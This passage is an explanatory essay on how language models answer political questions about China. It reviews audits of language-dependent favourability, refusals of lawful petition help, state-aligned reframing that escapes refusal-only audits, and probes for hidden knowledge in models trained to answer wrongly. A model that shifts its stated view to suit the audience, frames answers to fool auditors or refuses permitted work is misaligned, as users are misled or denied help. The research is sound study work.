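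Chinese speakers might simply think more highly of their government, and models might learn this from text the state did not influence. To test this, the researchers looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one of its official languages. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, models were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly less so in the local one. National pride alone wouldn't produce this pattern. But this is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways.

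On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated several of these tests with models available in 2026. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models completed state media phrases far more often than the older ones. Across 38 countries, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89).

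More capable models have not closed the gap between languages so far. In the original study, the larger model from each company showed a bigger gap than the smaller one. Judges chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable for 84% of GPT-4o's pairs and 73% of GPT-3.5's. This result is consistent with the idea that capable models converge when evidence constrains a claim, because two answers can contain the same facts about the party and still differ in favourability, for example by putting different facts first.

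The gap suggests that these models were not simply reporting a settled judgement, because asking in Chinese doesn't change what China's leaders have done. A person who praised a government in one language and criticised it in another would probably be adapting to the audience.

### What Chinese rules demand of developers

Chinese developers also work under rules about what their models may produce, so training text can't explain everything. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion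 must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Article 21 sets penalties under existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces these rules. It reported that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. Its staff have also tested how models answer politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive content.

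The rules don't mention what-if claims, but a developer has good reason to fear that the answer "China would have done better without the party" would count as something that "harms the nation's image". Nobody gets into trouble when a model answers that the party prevented chaos, and no later event can embarrass the developer by proving that answer wrong. The rules also cover training text, so even habits a model was never rewarded for may partly reflect official choices.

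Governments and companies elsewhere also try to influence what models say about politics. In May 2025, the American company xAI said an unauthorised change had steered its chatbot Grok towards one political topic. That July, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, which is a good standard for most what-ifs. But the order also names diversity programmes as an example of ideological dogma, so the government partly decides what counts as neutral. Unlike the Chinese rules, which restrict the services the public can use, the order applies only to what agencies buy.

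### From refusing to reframing

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

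Training text is unlikely to be the main cause, because each model would then behave very differently in Chinese and English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign developers. The gap between developers also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain it. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the rules took effect, though its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals, but regulation is still the most likely explanation.

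Users who get a refusal can tell that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that newer models may give users less warning. They collected 21,708 answers from nine open models that interpret both pictures and text, on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. They scored refusal separately from "state-aligned framing", in which an answer advances the government's account. For example, a model might describe the famous photograph of a man facing a column of tanks as a military parade.

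The sample included four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Refused | Gave a state-aligned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Typical answers also became about four times as long. The newest model was somewhat larger than the first and had a different design, so a change in political training may not be the only cause. The scoring is also uncertain, because human experts often disagreed about which answers were state-aligned. The language model that did the scoring missed more than half of the answers that most of these experts judged state-aligned, so the true rates may be higher.

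If answers to what-if questions have changed in the same way, an older Qwen model would often have declined to say whether China needed the 1989 crackdown, while a newer one would more often give the official answer. The newer model would look more open in a test that only counted refusals.

Both training text and the developers' choices seem to contribute to this framing. The seven Chinese models gave state-aligned answers to 18.7% of Chinese prompts and 7.1% of English ones. The two foreign models did so for 6.4% and 1.6%. Training text, unlike Chinese rules, can explain why the foreign models leaned further towards Beijing in Chinese. The Chinese models' higher rates in both languages suggest that something else also contributes, although with only two foreign models, the difference could be due to chance.

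In 2025, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested the chatbots DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. According to its *Controlling information in the age of AI*, all three described China's system as superior to Western democracy. They said that money and interest groups manipulate Western democracy and that it divides society. The claim that it divides society is a long-run causal claim, because it blames a political system for a gradual social harm. When the testers asked about a lead-poisoning scandal affecting hundreds of children, DeepSeek's answer expressed confidence that the party's leadership could resolve such problems but didn't say when.

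The testers got almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, which could be a result of loyalty training. But they tested finished products, and some of the censorship happened outside the model. When Liu Xiaobo's name began to appear in DeepSeek's list of Nobel laureates, the whole answer vanished from the screen. Evidently, the model had started to answer correctly and a separate filter removed the text.

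Other audits concentrate on checkable claims. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports a test of only ten claims by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Five Chinese chatbots repeated or failed to correct false claims favourable to Beijing 60% of the time. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, asked models to write social media posts promoting various claims. With one exception, the Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to promote well-founded criticism of China than to promote comparable harmless claims. A reluctance to promote false claims can't be the only reason for this difference.

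DeepSeek doesn't always follow the official line. Later in the Korean conversation, after a series of increasingly leading questions, it criticised China's repression in Xinjiang and described Xi's conduct as dictatorial. It had first concluded that China could not become a democracy, but later allowed that economic trouble, discontent and foreign pressure might change the regime in the long run. This was one person's test, and the model could have been adapting its answers to the questioner instead of revealing its own view. The test does show that the model could give answers other than its first.

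### The same request about another country

A model's claim that a ruling party is necessary might reflect a general assumption that one-party states are fragile. Researchers can rule this out by changing only the country in the question. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

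| Developers | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels instead when the cities were Chinese. General caution can't explain this, because the requested activity was the same. The American models' refusals may reflect concern for the user, since organising a petition is more dangerous in China than in Canada. A difference between countries therefore doesn't have to come from loyalty to a government.

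The Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people in support of the government more often (54%) than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (42%). Political scientists have found a similar pattern among China's social media censors, who often allow complaints but suppress anything that could bring people together. The models are less selective, since they also refuse many requests for ordinary criticism.

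Switching the requests from English to Chinese narrowed the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country from about 62 percentage points to about 20. The share of answers that avoided the request without openly refusing rose from 2% to 23%. Counting these evasions as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still narrower than in English. An audit that counted only open refusals would therefore have understated how often the models withheld help in Chinese.

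### Has anyone tested what-if claims?

None of these audits measures what-if claims separately. Waight and colleagues measure how favourable answers are to governments. Pan and Xu count refusals and false answers, and Liu and colleagues count refusals to help. Yang and colleagues come closer because they label answers that advance the official narrative, which may include what-ifs, but they give the same label to answers that misdescribe a photograph. Quelle and colleagues note that some propaganda, such as the prediction that Ukraine cannot win its war, can't be called true or false, but their scores combine such claims with plain falsehoods.

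In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues tested how five models describe 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they prepared a factual account and a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. They asked the models for museum labels, speeches, newspaper articles and other texts. Under neutral prompts, between 11% and 32% of the answers were not closer to the factual account than to the distorted one. This rose to between 81% and 97% when the prompts asked for the distorted version. The models could evidently write either version on request, so a single text is weak evidence of which one a model treats as true. The study did not test claims about what would have happened otherwise, since all 500 items concern what did happen.

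The closest test to a what-if audit is Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*. These researchers, most of them at Taiwan AI Labs, turned 1,200 news stories into general questions that required causal or counterfactual reasoning. They removed the names, places and dates. One of their examples asks how cities' economies might adjust if everyone worked remotely. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in three forms, and GPT-4o looked for signs of Chinese state propaganda in the answers:

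| Language of the question | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong) | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| English | 0.1% | 0.2% |

On international relations, the Simplified Chinese rates rose to 23% and 17%. Language mattered far more than the developer, which is the opposite of what Pan and Xu found. The choice of questions probably explains the difference. Pan and Xu asked about subjects that Chinese censors are known to suppress, which a developer would also cover in loyalty training. A question about remote work gives a developer nothing to censor, so the model's answer follows the patterns in its training text. OpenAI's model, which follows no Chinese rules, also gave answers resembling state propaganda much more often in Simplified Chinese.

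Official what-ifs could fall into either group. A question about a China without the party is sensitive, and loyalty training probably affects the answer a lot. The developer may overlook a question about whether strict population limits help poor countries grow, even though it concerns one of the government's main claims. On that question, a Chinese model and an American one could give the same official-sounding answer because both learned it from the same text.

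Huang and colleagues' questions name no governments, so they can't test claims about particular ones. GPT-4o flagged any answer that showed even a slight sign of at least one of five features, so an answer might be flagged for nothing more than a favourable Chinese example. One person checked a small sample of its judgements.

A better test would combine the methods of these studies. Researchers could ask a model, in several languages, how likely civil war would be within five years of the ruling party's fall in China, Vietnam and an invented country with China's size, income and institutions. Suppose the model answers 60% for China in Chinese and 25% in English, and 20% for the invented country in both languages. The evidence about China doesn't depend on the language of the question, so at least one of the two answers about China isn't the model's best estimate. The difference between 25%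 and 20% could reflect facts about China that the invented country's description left out.

The same test would work for claims made by democracies. Researchers could ask a model in English and Arabic whether Iraq would have been more violent if the United States had not invaded in 2003, or in French and Vietnamese whether colonial rule made Vietnam richer. If the model's estimate changed with the language, it would be reproducing national accounts. A consistent estimate could still be wrong, and the model could have learned the same official answer in every language.

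### Looking for the answer a model does not give

Models sometimes make distinctions that they don't act on. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests in their experiment instead of fulfilling them. The three models that completed the whole task correctly recognised 95% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although the Chinese models had refused many of them. An inability to tell criticism from organising therefore doesn't explain the refusals.

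Researchers can also train a simple program, called a probe, to predict whether a statement is true from the numbers a model computes while reading it. In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between the honest and dishonest settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The models still held much of the correct information when they gave wrong answers.

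A model that has gone through loyalty training might similarly retain an internal estimate of what would have happened without the party. If a probe trained on checkable facts contradicted the model's answer, that would be a reason to distrust the answer. But nobody could check whether the probe was right about the what-if. Mallen and colleagues could tell when their probe had succeeded because they knew the correct answers to all their questions. For official what-ifs, people would have to trust that the probe's accuracy on facts transfers to events that never happened.

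Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no correct answers, in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022). Their probe reads a claim and its denial, and gives each a probability. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

[p(claim) + p(denial) − 1]<sup>2</sup> + [the smaller of p(claim) and p(denial)]<sup>2</sup>

The first part requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second part stops the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. On ordinary questions with known answers, the method stayed accurate even when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly.

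The method has two weaknesses when applied to official what-ifs. First, the official account is as consistent as the truth, so a probe that gives 1 to "the party prevented chaos" and 0 to its denial has a penalty of zero, as does a probe that reverses the two. Second, features other than truth can satisfy the method's conditions, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (2023). When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. In a model trained on Chinese state media, it might find the party's opinion.

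The penalty also favours certainty. If the best estimate of the risk of chaos is 30%, a probe that gives 30% gets a penalty of 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 0.09, while a probe that gives 0% or 100% gets none. This does little harm on questions with a definite answer that the model knows, but on a what-if that evidence leaves open, it would push the probe to be more confident than anyone should be.

A model may also have no hidden estimate for a probe to find. It can predict what party newspapers and exiled dissidents write without estimating who is right. If it repeats the newspapers in Chinese and the dissidents in English, it may have no separate estimate behind those answers.
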